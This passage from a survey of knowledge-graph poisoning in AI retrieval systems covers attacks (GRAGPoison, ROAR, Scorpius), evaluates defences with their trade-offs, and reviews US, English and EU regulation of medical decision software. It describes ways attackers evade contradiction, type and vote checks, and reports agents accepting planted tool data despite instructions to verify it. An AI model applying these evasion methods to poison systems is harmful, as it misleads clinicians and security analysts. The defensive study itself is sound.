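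Liang and colleagues tested whether perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, could separate planted passages from genuine ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 for passages generated with GPT-4o and 0.68 for passages from Llama, a smaller model. Catching 80% of the Llama passages meant also flagging 60% of the genuine text. In a collection of 10,000 genuine documents and ten planted ones, that would mean catching eight planted documents and flagging 6,000 genuine ones. An attacker can avoid even this much detection by using a better model.

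Some newer systems compare each new fact with those already stored. *WorldDB* (2026), a graph-based memory system, extracts candidate facts from a text, matches them to known entities and checks them for contradictions before saving them. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) requires every fact to fit a fixed pattern of types and relations. It also distinguishes facts that can't both be true from facts that were true at different times and facts that differ only in how specific they are. *TOKI* (2026), which manages the memory of AI agents, resolves contradictions but keeps the rejected fact in an audit record. If one entry lists Alice's medication as penicillin and a later one lists amoxicillin, one becomes the current value and the other remains recoverable, which could help staff undo a planted change.

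These checks suit ordinary inconsistencies, but a careful attacker could avoid them. *TOKI* treats two facts as contradictory only if the periods when they are true overlap. GRAGPoison presents its false fact as a recent replacement for the true one, so the periods don't overlap if the software records the dates as the text gives them. ROAR adds only types of link that the graph already contains, so a check on types would accept the new links. Many of them wouldn't contradict anything either, because a product such as BusyBox can be the target of many kinds of malware.

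A 2026 protocol uses timestamps and confidence to choose between conflicting relations before they enter the graph. Relying on dates is risky because a false claim with a recent date could have an advantage.

A system can check whether a passage comes from an approved document instead of judging whether the passage is true. A test on the building-regulations system used a list of approved documents in a filter that ranked passages partly by whether their file was on the list and matched a recorded digital fingerprint. With the filter, the attack succeeded on 2.3% of poisoned questions, down from 15.7%, and the system answered 86% of them correctly, up from 42%. It refused none of these questions. On a clean copy of the graph, accuracy didn't change with one version of the filter but fell by 32 percentage points with another, which compared search results differently.

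The test used only the weaker of the thesis's two main attacks, the one aimed at shared graph facts. Attackers who knew how the defence worked did no better, because none of their passages reached the model. But the thesis assumed that attackers couldn't change the list of documents, and a real attacker might instead try to insert a false statement into a document already on it.

The list also had a gap, because the system applied it only after building the graph from all the documents, listed or not. In another test, the thesis added a genuine 2026 amendment to the regulations but left it off the list. The system correctly answered 17 of the 20 questions that depended on the amendment, and 3 of 20 without it. The amendment's wording had reached the model through the graph's descriptions of nodes and links, as false claims had. The list therefore did little harm here partly because it blocked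 less than it seemed to.

To close the gap, an organisation would have to apply the list before building the graph. Every new document, true or false, would then wait until someone approved it. Hospitals can probably accept that delay for treatment guidelines, but security teams would get warnings about new attacks later.

### Removing facts that don't fit

Defenders can look for false facts already in the graph by checking how well each fact fits its surroundings. Xi and colleagues expected planted facts to fit badly. In an embedding system, a fact fits well if the first node's position, shifted by the relation, is close to the second node's. They scored every fact this way, removed the worst-fitting 10% or 30%, and measured HIT@5 on ordinary questions.

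| Share removed | Facts deleted, security graph | Vulnerability HIT@5 | Facts deleted, medical graph | Diagnosis HIT@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 10% | about 99,600 | 0.93 | about 565,000 | 0.84 |
| 30% | about 298,800 | 0.72 | about 1,694,000 | 0.67 |

ROAR's default attack adds only 100 facts. Even if the 10% filter caught all of them in the security graph, it would delete about 995 true facts for each false one. Having people review the flagged facts instead would preserve the true ones, but at one minute per fact, 99,600 facts would take 1,660 hours. Reviewing only new facts is more realistic. If a graph gains 1,000 facts a day, one person could review the worst-fitting 10% in less than two hours a day.

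Stricter filtering hurt users about as much as the attacker. Xi and colleagues raised the share of facts removed from 10% to 30%. With poisoning alone, the attacker's answer to vulnerability questions then appeared in the top five 23 percentage points less often, and the right answer to ordinary vulnerability questions appeared 21 points less often. The combined attack was less sensitive to filtering because the bait made up for some of the deleted facts.

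The invented camera map shows why false facts may not stand out. The camera has true links to malware A at (4, 3) and malware B at (4, 2). A ROAR-style attacker adds three false links to malware near (6.1, 1.2). After training, the camera settles at about (2.3, 2.7), the average of the positions that would fit each of the five links exactly, and "targeted by" leads from there to about (5.3, 1.7). This point is 1.0 away from the malware in the false links, but 1.8 away from A and 1.3 away from B. The false links now fit better than the true ones, so a filter that removed the worst-fitting link would delete the true link to A.

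Real nodes often have many more true links than this camera, which makes such a reversal harder. But an attacker who expected the filter could add more facts, choosing ones that have a weaker effect but fit existing patterns better. The filter may also be most likely to reject the most valuable true facts, because a new discovery or an unusual piece of malware also fits existing patterns badly.

The filter that Yang and colleagues used against Scorpius had the same trade-off. Only its strictest level, which also removes the most true links, substantially weakened the attack. Their test was harder than Xi and colleagues' in one respect, because Scorpius selects its false links partly for how likely they are to escape notice.

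### Training the system to ignore bait

Filtering the graph can't stop query misguiding, because the bait is in the evidence rather than the graph. Xi and colleagues instead tried adversarial training, which means training a system on examples of the attack it should resist. They used ROAR to add bait to ordinary training questions, kept the original right answers, and trained the system to give those answers despite the bait.

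This defence reduced the success of backdoor attacks, especially when the training questions contained more pieces of bait than the attacker used. It helped much less against targeted attacks, because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. It couldn't help against attacks that only plant facts, because their questions contain no bait.

An attacker who knew about the training could therefore add more bait or switch to poisoning the graph. Because bait looks like ordinary evidence, a medical system trained to disregard an extra symptom might also disregard one that should change the diagnosis.

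### Ranking sources by credibility

Defenders can also judge a statement by its source. Jia and colleagues designed AuthRank for security reports because a claim about a new threat is hard to check and attackers can easily copy the style of a genuine report. It gives each document a score for how much support it has from other documents, in four steps:

1. A language model compares pairs of similar documents and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the earlier one. The rating becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one, like a citation.
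2. PageRank turns these links into authority. Every document starts with a small equal share and passes 85% of its authority to the documents it links to, in proportion to the weights.
3. After a set period, a document's authority declines with age, by one percentage point a month in the tests.
4. The software adds the average authority of the authors' earlier documents and rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

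Suppose a report has an authority of 0.2 and links to two earlier documents with weights of 0.9 and 0.3. It passes on 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. Three quarters of that (about 0.13) goes to the first document and one quarter (about 0.04) to the second.

For each question, the system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, choosing those most similar to the question, then keeps the half with the highest authority scores. It also gives the language model these scores and instructs it to favour authoritative sources. Retrieving by similarity first prevents a famous but irrelevant document from crowding out a useful one.

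On a general set of questions with one to five poisoned documents each, AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points in most cases. In that test, AuthRank used only the links between documents, because the collection had no dates or authors.

There is much less evidence on threat intelligence. Jia and colleagues used about 300 excerpts and five questions, each with ten planted passages. The system answered four questions correctly. One was which country the hacking group Cozy Bear belongs to, and the planted passages gave the answer as China. The best genuine source, Wikipedia, scored 0.92 and the best planted one 0.31, so the model answered Russia. On the fifth question, about the purpose of the group Scattered Spider, the search retrieved only planted passages. AuthRank can't recover a true answer that the search didn't find, but none of these passages scored above 0.22,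 and the model declined to answer rather than give a false one.

Another test imitated an attacker who publishes a fake blog post describing an internet address as harmless before using it in an attack. Without AuthRank, the model replied that the address was benign, but with AuthRank it replied that it didn't know, which would at least give an analyst a reason to investigate.

The main drawback is that a true report can look as weak as a false one. The first account of a new attack has no later documents to support it, so it gets a low score if its author is unknown. Security teams often need these reports most, and Jia and colleagues didn't measure how many genuine ones AuthRank would suppress.

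They also assumed an attacker who didn't know about the scores. An attacker who knew about them could publish under a trusted author's name, or post a series of reports over several weeks, each continuing the last. GRAGPoison already creates supporting links around its false facts, and a similar method might produce false support for a document.

Liang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea on general questions. They labelled planted passages as three out of five for trustworthiness and genuine ones as five out of five. GRAGPoison's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. Every label was correct because the researchers knew which passages they had planted, but a real rating system would make mistakes. Using the ratings to choose passages, not just to label them, might work better.

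Another possible defence is to take a vote among sources. RobustRAG, which Jia and colleagues describe, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, so that a few false documents can't decide the result. This works only while the false documents are in the minority. In Jia and colleagues' test, the search on Cozy Bear returned only one genuine article, so the planted passages would have won the vote.

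### Checking a GraphRAG answer

Other defences check the question or answer for signs of an attack and leave the sources unchanged. Liang and colleagues tested three of these defences against GRAGPoison and found them largely ineffective.

Rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success rate by 2.9 percentage points on medical questions and not at all on security questions. A reworded question about Stuxnet still mentions Stuxnet, so the software finds the same nodes and the same false link.

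Letting the model draw on its training as well as the retrieved documents lowered attack success by 5.8 points in medicine and 0.9 in security. This defence is limited because the model's training may not cover the topic, and because GraphRAG is designed to favour the documents over what the model learned in training.

Another defence had the system answer each question three times and used another model to compare the reasoning, because conflicting evidence might produce inconsistent answers. It stopped roughly 10% of the attacks on medical questions but was ineffective on security questions. It also takes several times as much computing per question.

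He tested two stricter checks alongside the approved list. One compared numbers in the graph with a table of 145 official values, such as minimum widths, but had no measurable effect. The table covered only about half of the questions, and the attack made false claims about when a rule applied, not about the number itself. A hospital could build a similar table of maximum doses, but an attacker could then make a false claim about which patients should get the drug.

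The other check used a small language model to test whether the cited evidence supported each sentence of an answer. If any sentence lacked clear support, the system withheld the answer and told the user to consult the original document. Used alone, this check cut the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 4.6%, mostly because the system refused to answer. It refused 72% of the poisoned questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 42% to 5%. On questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In the main run, the check never found that the evidence contradicted an answer, only that the evidence didn't confirm it.

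Combining the answer check with the approved list lowered the attack's success rate to zero, but the system then answered only 19% of the poisoned questions correctly, compared with 86% with the list alone. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless the researchers also report how many questions the system refused. Xi and colleagues are probably right that no single measure will be enough, but adding another can make a system less useful.

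An answer check also has a basic weakness against poisoning. If a planted document says that a drug is safe and the answer cites that document, the evidence supports the answer even if the claim is false. One of the adaptive attacks in the thesis placed a sentence of false support beside each false claim to exploit this. It did no better than the ordinary attack, but the attacker had only one attempt and couldn't revise the text after seeing how the check responded.

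He's review covers other defences from 2026. HoG-GRAG, built for GraphRAG, splits a question into steps, looks for inconsistencies at each step, and removes the nodes and links that seem to cause them. LedgerRAG records the evidence behind each claim and decides whether to search again based on the evidence's date, the authority of its source and any conflicts. RAGuard, built for plain document retrieval, removes each retrieved document in turn and flags any whose removal changes the answer. An attacker could try to defeat this last test by planting several documents that make the same claim, so that removing any one of them doesn't change the answer.

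HoG-GRAG and LedgerRAG compare sources with one another, not with an independent record of the truth. They could struggle with a new threat or a rare disease, for which there may be few sources to compare.

### Giving an agent a second source

The most promising check for agents was access to a second source of information. *Oracle Poisoning* repeated the test with the false security function, but gave three models a second tool that searched the source code, where no such function existed. With the graph alone, all three models had accepted the claim every time. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted it in ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight (25%), with two other trials excluded because they failed for technical reasons. Most often, the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended further investigation.

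The numbers are small, and the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depends on how its four "mixed" answers out of ten are scored. The second source was also unusually clear, because a function that isn't in the code doesn't exist.

In another experiment, an agent could look up the developers' work records, which didn't mention the false function. The agent still accepted the claim, saying that not every change appears in those records. This was a reasonable point, since missing records prove little. Many second sources in medicine are more like the work records than the source code. If a second database doesn't list a drug interaction, the drugs may be safe together, or nobody may have entered the interaction yet.

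An attacker would have to corrupt both sources, which is much harder if they are independent. In the software company, an attacker would have to get a change to the code past the developers' review. The defender has to run an extra search for each important claim, and sometimes a person has to spend time settling a disagreement between the sources.

Showing agents the graph's history worked against some attacks. Agents flagged an added function as suspicious when they could see that an earlier version of the graph lacked it. But the history gave almost no protection when an attacker changed an existing entry. *Oracle Poisoning* suggests checking whether the source code contains a matching change, but leaves testing this to future work.

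The researchers told the models to verify all tool results independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised, but this didn't help. The instructions appeared in the models' reasoning, yet the models still accepted the false data.

The researchers also tried two follow-up questions after the model had answered. In one, they asked in general terms whether any of the evidence might be unreliable. In the other, they named the suspicious entry and asked whether an attacker could have planted it. The table shows how often each model then raised a concern about the data, in about 30 trials per model.

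| Follow-up question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, with false data | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| General, with genuine data | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Naming the entry, with false data | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The general question made the models equally suspicious of true and false data, so their suspicion didn't help identify which data was false. The specific question appears to work far better, but its results cover only false data, so they don't show whether the models could tell it from genuine data. The test tool also returned the same result whatever the model searched for, which may have made the data look odd once the question drew attention to it. And a defender who already knows which entry to ask about has done most of the work of finding the false data.

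### Using a graph to check a language model

A knowledge graph can also serve as a defence. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study behind the simulated attack that NYU Langone describes. The models trained on false medical text scored as well as clean models on the standard tests for medical language models, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

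The researchers then checked the models' output against relations stored in biomedical knowledge graphs, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The F1 score, which combines this share with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. This implies that about 80% of the alarms were correct. For every 1,000 harmful passages, the check would miss 81 and raise about 225 false alarms. If harmful passages are rarer in everyday use than in the test, false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms.

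The check is useful because the graph doesn't share the language model's training, but it depends on the graph being accurate. Suppose a corrupted model recommends a drug for a disease the drug doesn't treat. A sound graph has no link between the two, so the check raises an alarm. If someone has planted that link, the recommendation passes. A single false paper could even introduce the same error into both the model's training data and the graph, and the check would then miss it.

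Facts missing from the graph cause false alarms. The check may flag a correct statement about a new treatment because nobody has added the treatment to the graph yet. The check also can't test kinds of information that the graph doesn't record. If the graph stores only which drugs treat which diseases, the check can't detect a wrong dose, and an attacker who knew this could spread false doses.

Keeping the graph that checks answers separate from the one that supplies them would reduce the danger. A 2026 system reportedly does something similar for the memories of AI agents, with a verification graph outside the normal search process. Separate software isn't enough if the contents of both graphs come from the same source, as when both import DrugBank.

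## Assurance in health care

Publishers and hospitals checked medical reference information long before knowledge graph poisoning was a concern. Their checks are part of assurance, which means the tests, records, reviews and rules that give grounds for trusting a system in use. Most of these checks exist to catch honest mistakes, so a careful attacker may be able to write a false claim that passes them.

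### How editors keep medical knowledge accurate

At a publisher of drug information, editors with medical or pharmacy training read a source before entering a claim from it. They can reject a claim that contradicts basic pharmacology, and they are unlikely to confuse multiple sclerosis with mitral stenosis. But they don't see the patients a paper describes, so a well-made fabrication looks to them like a genuine study.

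Groups that write treatment guidelines also grade the evidence. Under GRADE, a widely used system, evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty and evidence from observational studies at "low". Reviewers then lower the grade if, for example, the studies are small or their results conflict. The Surgisphere paper on hydroxychloroquine was observational, so its evidence would have started at "low" despite the study's size. Evidence from an invented randomised trial would start at "high", because reviewers assign the starting grade on the assumption that the trial took place.

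Grading evidence protects a graph only if each fact keeps its grade. Many graphs record only whether a "treats" link exists, so a link based on one weak study looks the same as one based on 20 good trials.

Publishers issue their databases in numbered releases, so staff can compare two versions and restore the older one. Software can check a graph's sources against lists of retracted papers if the graph records which paper each fact came from. Before a hospital switches on new content, its pharmacists can enter orders for invented patients and see whether the right warnings appear. Once the content is in use, staff report incidents.

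| Practice | A planted fact it could catch | A planted fact it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial review | An implausible claim | A plausible claim in a well-made false paper |
| Evidence grading | A claim that rests on one weak study | A claim from an invented randomised trial |
| Numbered releases | A change that somebody notices when comparing versions | A change that nobody reads |
| Retraction checks | A claim from a paper that a journal has withdrawn | A claim from a paper that nobody suspects |
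| Local testing | One that removes a warning on the hospital's test list | One that removes any other warning |
| Incident reporting | One that causes a visible and surprising injury | One whose harm looks like ordinary illness |

A single false paper could get past all six. In a hypothetical example, someone publishes a fabricated study which finds that a newly approved antibiotic doesn't interact with warfarin, although it does. The editor finds one peer-reviewed paper and no evidence against it, so she records no interaction. She gives the evidence a low grade, but the doctor never sees the grade because the software displays grades only with warnings. No journal has retracted the paper, and the hospital compiled its test list before the drug existed, so the error would first be noticed when a patient bled.

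The drug's official label offers the best protection in this case. The regulator reviews the manufacturer's interaction studies before approving the label, and an outsider can't change the text by publishing a paper.

### Which software falls outside US device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as one. In 2016, Congress excluded decision support software that meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

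1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart traces and genetic sequences.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

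The conditions are law, while the guidance is the agency's current interpretation and doesn't bind anyone. Software that advises patients or their carers still counts as a device.

Much of what a graph-based adviser might do falls outside the device rules if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. The FDA's examples include drug interaction warnings, reminders for preventive care, and treatment options matched to a guideline. The agency also says it won't enforce the rules against software that gives only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This can cover software that names a specific antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). A sepsis alarm remains a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and the doctor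 has no time to examine the reasons.

The hypothetical adviser that omitted warfarin could therefore reach US hospitals without FDA review, even though the omission could kill a patient.

The FDA also expects recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed papers, clinical guidelines and textbooks. A program that bases a specific diagnosis on information it can't trace to such sources remains a device. An adviser built on preprints would probably stay under regulation, and so might an embedding model that recommends a drug because it has inferred a missing link. The law firm Covington notes that the agency doesn't squarely address how AI products could meet the four conditions, or how it will treat new kinds of data. It is therefore unclear how the FDA would treat a graph that combines official guidelines with thousands of papers that only software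 has processed. Peer review is also a weak safeguard, as the Surgisphere papers showed.

The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, conclude that makers can now disclose less detail about how their software works. They also worry about software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses without proper validation. The FDA still gives automation bias as the reason for the review condition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 aerospace paper. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the recent trials with doctors and medical students support the concern.

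### When the cited source is false

The FDA recommends that makers meet the review condition by describing the software's method, data and validation studies in plain language. It also recommends that the output show which patient information the software used and what was missing. In one of the agency's examples, a program ranks depression treatments from a database of clinical studies but doesn't give the doctor the full study reports, so it remains a device. A LightRAG system might fail the condition for a similar reason, because its descriptions of nodes and links don't record which document each statement came from.

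If the software meets the condition and the doctor opens every source it cites, what she finds depends on where the error arose.

| What went wrong | What the doctor finds | Does she catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software misread a true paper | A paper that doesn't support the advice | Probably |
| An intruder wrote the fact directly into the graph | No source, or one that doesn't match | Probably |
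| A journal retracted the paper | A retraction notice, if the link leads to the current record | Probably |
| The paper is false and nobody has noticed | A paper that supports the advice | Probably not |
| False facts moved a node in an embedding system | Perhaps a list of true facts about the recommended drug | Probably not |
| A warning is missing | Nothing to open | No |

A doctor who checks a recommendation against its source can catch errors introduced between the source and the screen. If the source itself is false, reading it may make her more confident in the wrong advice. Checking 30 recommendations a day at two minutes each would also take her an hour.

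More usefully, a footnote in the FDA's guidance says that software which warns about drug interactions should display its source prominently and link directly to a trusted and current one, such as DailyMed, the US government's collection of drug labels. The link gives the doctor a second source that the author of a false paper can't alter. But it appears with the warning, so it doesn't help when the software fails to warn. A supplier could partly fix this by listing every pair of drugs the software had checked, with a link to the relevant label even where it found no interaction. The doctor could then look up any pair she was unsure about.

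### Security rules for regulated devices

Software that counts as a device and can connect to the internet must meet US cybersecurity requirements that took effect in March 2023. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, maintain processes that keep the product secure, and issue updates, which must come as soon as possible for critical flaws. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and other ready-made components in the product.

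Congress wrote these duties for software flaws, and they only partly cover false facts in a knowledge graph. If an intruder adds a false fact through a poorly protected import account, the account is a security flaw and the manufacturer has to fix it. If the same fact comes from a published paper, the import worked as intended and there may be nothing to patch. The manufacturer would then have to treat it as a quality problem, by investigating complaints, correcting the product and reporting any death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to.

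The bill of materials has a similar limit, because it would name the database program that holds the graph but not the papers its facts came from. The US rules don't require a list of knowledge sources, but a manufacturer could keep one, with the version of each source and the facts taken from it. If a journal retracted a paper, staff could then find every affected fact in minutes.

Updating an adviser's medical knowledge may also require a new FDA review if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Repeated reviews are impractical for an adviser that takes in new papers every week. US law therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes what it will change and how it will test each change. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review. A plan could cover monthly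 guideline updates, for example, with a full test of interaction warnings before each release. Faster updates deliver corrections sooner, but also any planted facts that the tests miss.

Makers of interaction checkers that Congress excluded from the device rules have none of these duties. The federal security rule for health data doesn't cover a graph of drug facts, because the rule protects patients' records and the graph contains none. A hospital that wants a supplier to protect such a graph has to require that in the contract.

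### Clinical safety cases in England

The English health service takes a different approach, which covers decision support whether or not it counts as a medical device. The DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use them. Under both, a clinical safety officer, who must be an experienced and registered clinician, oversees a hazard log and a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

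An organisation that adopts a product must check that the developer has met DCB0129 and then assess the clinical risks itself, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. This assessment is useful for knowledge graphs because some faults exist only in one organisation's system. The thyroid reminder in Boston failed when a drug's code changed inside the hospital's own system, a change that an outside supplier might never have seen.

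The legal status of the standards is confusing. The AI and Digital Regulations Service tells developers that compliance is a legal requirement, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. A change in the law in July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply" for information standards, and another in February 2026 allowed the duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use both powers when it revises the two standards, but hasn't yet done so. Suppliers may already face a stricter duty through their contracts, because NHS England's *Clinical Safety* standard for IT suppliers, in effect since 20 July 2026, is mandatory.

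A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026. Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted to keep mandatory standards but found gaps in them, including in the governance of AI. They also thought the existing compliance checks were too weak.

NHS England credits the standards with helping to find and reduce clinical risks, and says that organisations have trained thousands of safety officers. It doesn't compare patient harm with and without a safety case. The first versions of the standards appeared in 2009, the same year as the coding error in the QRISK2 calculator. That error lasted until 2016, so the standards didn't expose every fault of this kind in widely used products.

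### The EU AI Act and data poisoning

The EU's AI Act is the only law discussed here that mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, which is the case for most medical devices that use AI, including decision support.

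The main clause on attacks, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate "the training data set (data poisoning)". It also covers tampering with ready-made components used in training, and inputs designed to make a model fail.

How well this wording fits depends on the system's design. An embedding model trains on the graph, so planting facts in the graph is data poisoning in the Act's sense. GraphRAG reads the graph only when answering a question, so the graph is not a training set. A planted fact might instead count as an input designed to make the model fail, as would bait in a patient's record. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, an EU Joint Research Centre report on the draft law, concluded that the security requirement applies to the whole AI system.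 On that reading, a provider has to protect the graph whatever its technical role. Courts and regulators have not yet settled the point.

They won't do so soon, because these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education.

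Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that systems already on the market by the deadline must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because the test concerns design, new facts probably wouldn't count as a significant change. An adviser launched in 2027 for private hospitals might therefore take in new papers for many years without having to meet Article 15. It would still have to meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to manage risks and protect software against unauthorised access.

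The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. The European Union has given the European Commission power to limit AI Act requirements where device law protects people equally well. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed simpler device rules. Under these, according to Taylor Wessing, the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with six abstentions, to remove requirements that appear in both laws and to have the Commission write rules tailored to medical AI. The full Parliament is expected to vote in its session of 14–17 December, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report by Calea Europeană. Negotiations with the member states would follow.

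The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such tests, but the objection isn't only commercial. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* made a similar argument against an earlier plan, under which medical AI would have kept the "high-risk" label but lost the duties that go with it. The effect on protection against poisoning depends on whether the tailored rules keep an equivalent of Article 15.

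The same reform would accept weaker evidence that a device works. According to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*, the Commission wants the clinical data supporting a device to include published studies that have not been peer reviewed, and the health committee's position also allows this. A manufacturer could then cite preprints as evidence that a graph-based adviser works, although the change does not concern the facts in the adviser's graph.

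### Managing a risk that nobody can estimate

Device manufacturers around the world organise this kind of work with ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management. It is voluntary, but regulators in the US and the EU recognise it as a way to meet their own requirements. The manufacturer lists hazards, traces how each could lead to harm, and estimates the risk from the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability often has two parts:

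probability of harm = probability of a hazardous situation × probability that the situation causes harm

Suppose one prescription in 1,000 involves a dangerous pair of drugs with no warning, and one in 50 of those patients bleeds seriously. The probability of harm is then 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000, or about two patients in every 100,000 prescriptions.

This works for accidents, because past failures help to estimate the first number, but it works badly for attacks. There are no confirmed cases of poisoned clinical graphs to count, and an attacker chooses which warning to remove. Choosing a pair that appears in one prescription in 100 would make the expected harm ten times greater. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a security weakness instead of estimating how often it will happen. ISO 14971 also lets them consider the possible consequences alone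 when they can't estimate a probability.

The standard ranks ways of reducing risk. The best is a design that removes the hazard, such as giving an AI agent an account that can't change the graph. Protective measures come next, such as a second interaction checker that uses a different source, and information for the user comes last. The US exclusion for decision support relies on this weakest measure, because the clinician's review replaces the regulator's.

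A companion guide, AAMI 34971, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning and covers data quality problems. In May 2025, US security agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. They recommend tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. They also describe an attack in which someone edits a public website shortly before a data collector copies it. This attack could work against a graph that imports Wikidata. In November 2025, the US Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government, outlined a series of guides for 2026 on the security of AI in health care, covering staff training, cyber defence, governance, medical device design and risks from suppliers. All of this guidance is voluntary.

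### A sample safety case

A short safety case for an invented product shows how these ideas fit together. The product suggests antibiotics for adults who develop urinary infections in hospital. Its graph draws on a national guideline and official drug labels, and an editor approves every change.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Patients are no more likely to receive a dangerous combination of drugs than they were before the hospital introduced the adviser. |
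| Evidence | The adviser gave the right warning for all 300 dangerous combinations in a test. The hospital picked them at random from a list of 5,000. |
| Known hazard | A false or missing fact suppresses a warning, a doctor prescribes the combination, and the patient bleeds. A second checker with a different source reduces this risk, and staff can restore the previous release. |
| Remaining doubt | The test covered 6% of the list. Nobody has measured whether doctors check less carefully when they use the adviser. |

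When a random sample shows no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of tests, with 95% confidence. For 300 tests, that is 1%, so 50 of the 5,000 warnings could be missing. An attacker needs to remove only one, and a random sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including it.

The hospital can do much better by having software test all 5,000 combinations before every release. That would find any listed combination that lacks a warning, as long as the list doesn't come from the same source as the graph. Interactions not yet on the list would remain untested.

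The evidence is only about software, so it can't properly support a claim that is also about patients. For that, the hospital would have to compare prescriptions before and after it introduced the adviser. Until then, a cautious safety officer might approve the product only for patients who don't take high-risk drugs such as warfarin.

After launch, staff could watch how often each warning appears. The lead test reminder in Boston lost about 208 alerts a day, so a daily count would have exposed the failure almost at once. Counting works less well for warnings about rare combinations. If a warning normally appears at random about once a month, 37% of months will pass without it. Staff would have to wait three months for the probability of seeing no warnings to fall to 5%, low enough to justify an investigation, and by then three patients may have received the dangerous combination.

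### Which practices have evidence behind them

The practices differ widely in legal force, and several of the most useful ones against planted facts are voluntary.

| Practice | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Letting clinicians review the basis of a recommendation | Required in the US for software that wants to stay outside the device rules |
| Linking interaction warnings to a trusted, current source | Recommended by the FDA |
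| Security plan, updates and list of software components | Required in the US for devices that can connect to the internet |
| Risk management | Required for devices in the US and the EU; ISO 14971 is a voluntary way to do it |
| Clinical safety case | English health bodies must have regard to the standards; a stricter duty is proposed |
| Measures against data poisoning | Required for high-risk AI in the EU, but only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
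| EU rules tailored to medical AI | Proposed |
| Retraction checks and a full list of knowledge sources | Voluntary |

The best evidence that any of these practices reduces errors concerns local testing. Many US hospitals use a test from the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospitals, in which staff enter dangerous orders for invented patients and count how many the software catches. Classen and colleagues reported in 2020 that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so the software still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. Leung and colleagues reviewed 1,000 admissions at five hospitals in 2013 and found that a score five percentage points higher went with a 43% lower rate of preventable injuries from drugs. Five hospitals are too few to rule out other explanations, such as better staffing at the hospitals with better software. The test also measures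 only known dangers, so it wouldn't reveal a planted fact about a drug combination it doesn't include.

The closest evidence on the review condition is discouraging. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed most of the dangerous drugs when the alerts were wrong, even though they had a reliable drug reference, which is more help than the FDA's guidance guarantees.

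## Assurance in security operations

Intelligence analysts expect some sources to lie or repeat lies, so they grade a report before they rely on it. These grades could help protect a knowledge graph, but they can change or disappear when information is transferred from the report to the graph.

### Separate grades for the source and the claim

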